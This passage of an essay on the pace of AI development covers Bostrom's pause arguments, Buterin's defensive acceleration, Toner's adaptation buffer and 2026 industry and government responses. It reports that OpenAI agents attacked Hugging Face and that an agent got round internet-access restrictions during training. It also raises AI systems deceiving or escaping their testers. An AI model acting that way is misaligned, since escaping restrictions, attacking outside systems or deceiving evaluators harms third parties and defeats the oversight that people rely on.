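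Another objection is that people might get longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom models this possibility, and thinks it might make sense to delay superintelligence by 50 years if ordinary medicine were about to reduce the rate of age-related decline by 90%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his case for haste depends heavily on its being unlikely.

For a civilisation's ability to protect itself, the paper's dates matter less than its idea that an extra month with the finished system is more valuable than one several years earlier. Deaths from old age, however much people want to avoid them, are not a catastrophe that a civilisation must prevent or survive. The idea applies whichever deaths are counted, but it has a weakness. A system capable enough to study might already be able to escape or deceive its testers, and rivals would have the most reason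 to race at that moment.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. An early pause might discredit later ones. Work might move to secret military projects or less cooperative countries. If computer chips kept improving while AI research stopped, the end of the pause could bring a sudden and dangerous jump in AI capabilities. Enforcement might require oppressive policing, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

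### Speeding up the defences

People can also change the order of inventions without changing the date of superintelligence. Bostrom calls this *differential technological development*, which means slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. For example, if engineered pathogens became harder to make while AI research slowed down, alignment researchers would have more time and people would be in less danger in the meantime.

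Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay. He wants people to build technologies that protect everyone without giving anyone power over everyone else. His examples include cleaner indoor air, more secure software, tools for checking claims, and equipment that lets communities keep going when central supplies fail. He compares such technologies to Switzerland's mountains, which made the country hard to conquer and helped it govern itself. Most of this work can go ahead without a treaty because it doesn't require anyone to hold back.

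A defence that arrives slightly sooner can be far more useful, a point Forethought has made about AI tools. For example, if criminals will be able to make a certain virus in 36 months and a defence will take 40, people will be exposed for four months. Finishing the defence 10% faster would close that gap. If the defence would have taken ten years, finishing it 10% faster would still leave people exposed for six years.

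The weakness of the approach is that protective research can also create threats. In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, partly to prepare for future pandemics, and published its genetic sequence. They learned why it had been so deadly, but anyone who can make viruses can now use the sequence to recreate it.

Defensive projects can also speed up AI in general. A model built to find and repair software flaws is also better at programming, so it can help develop the next model. If such a project brings a defence forward by six months but the threat by four, defenders gain only two months. Air filters and stockpiled masks don't have this drawback, because they don't help anyone train an AI model. For the same money, they may therefore be a safer investment than defences that use AI.

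Most of these measures also wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin discussed what to do if one might arrive within a few years. He preferred to start with legal liability for harm. If stronger measures proved necessary, he suggested building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. That would give people time to prepare, but would also bring back the central control he had hoped defensive technology would make unnecessary.

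### How long is the warning?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in leading AI models and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner offers this preparation as an alternative to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation indefinitely.

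Toner thinks indefinite restriction would fail because of how AI costs change. Each new most advanced model costs more than the last, so governments can watch the few companies able to build it. But a particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, may need one of the world's best computing clusters at first and run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept falling. Governments could guard the mines and enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

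Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, which delays wide availability. Better forecasting can also lengthen it by giving defenders notice before a capability appears. In 2025 Toner judged that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already clearly foreseeable, so the time to prepare had begun.

The buffer is probably long enough to repair well-maintained software and buy masks, but not to rebuild much physical infrastructure. In computer security it is only four to seven months, which is how far freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones. A country that could install air-cleaning equipment in 5% of its buildings each year would reach only about 3% of them in seven months. The Covid vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took almost 11 months.

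Governments may also learn of a danger late. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond. It recommends a permanent forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need limits. That would help governments use more of the buffer, but ventilation systems would still take just as long to install.

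Work on defences that are slow to put in place therefore has to start before anyone knows exactly which threats they will need to counter. This is easiest with measures that protect against many threats at once, such as clean air or backup power.

Toner doesn't promise adaptation will succeed. If AI advanced so fast that society faced several new kinds of attack, economic upheaval and a possible loss of control within a few years, she would be pessimistic about its chances. She also excludes AI takeover from the argument. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

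### The argument over pace in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, a background risk of 0.1% a year would lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point over the delay. Ten years would also allow time for alignment research and for defences that are fairly slow to build, so the delay could easily be worth the added risk. But the proposal depends on governments spending the decade preparing, and on the slowdown lasting through several changes of leadership in many countries.

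The pauses companies have made were much shorter. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic also stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Such pauses are enough only if the danger comes from identifiable faults that engineers can fix in weeks. That may be true of a leaky test environment, but it is much less plausible for the general problem of verifying an AI system's aims.

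Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a broader plan in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Amodei's plan, much like Bostrom's later phase, uses time to study powerful systems before going further. It works only if the evaluators can recognise danger and the companies stop when the evaluators find it.

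President Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. This policy makes most sense if safety work can keep up with AI development at full speed, or if a US slowdown would mainly benefit China. The agreement with China that month did not limit how fast either country could develop AI.

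Without such a limit, a company that pauses alone can safely do so only for as long as it leads its rivals. Bostrom thinks this kind of pause has fewer dangers than a government ban, since it needs no new authority to enforce and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts any company's lead at a few months at most. He suggests that if rivals were level, the United States and China might agree to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the main data centres were idle.
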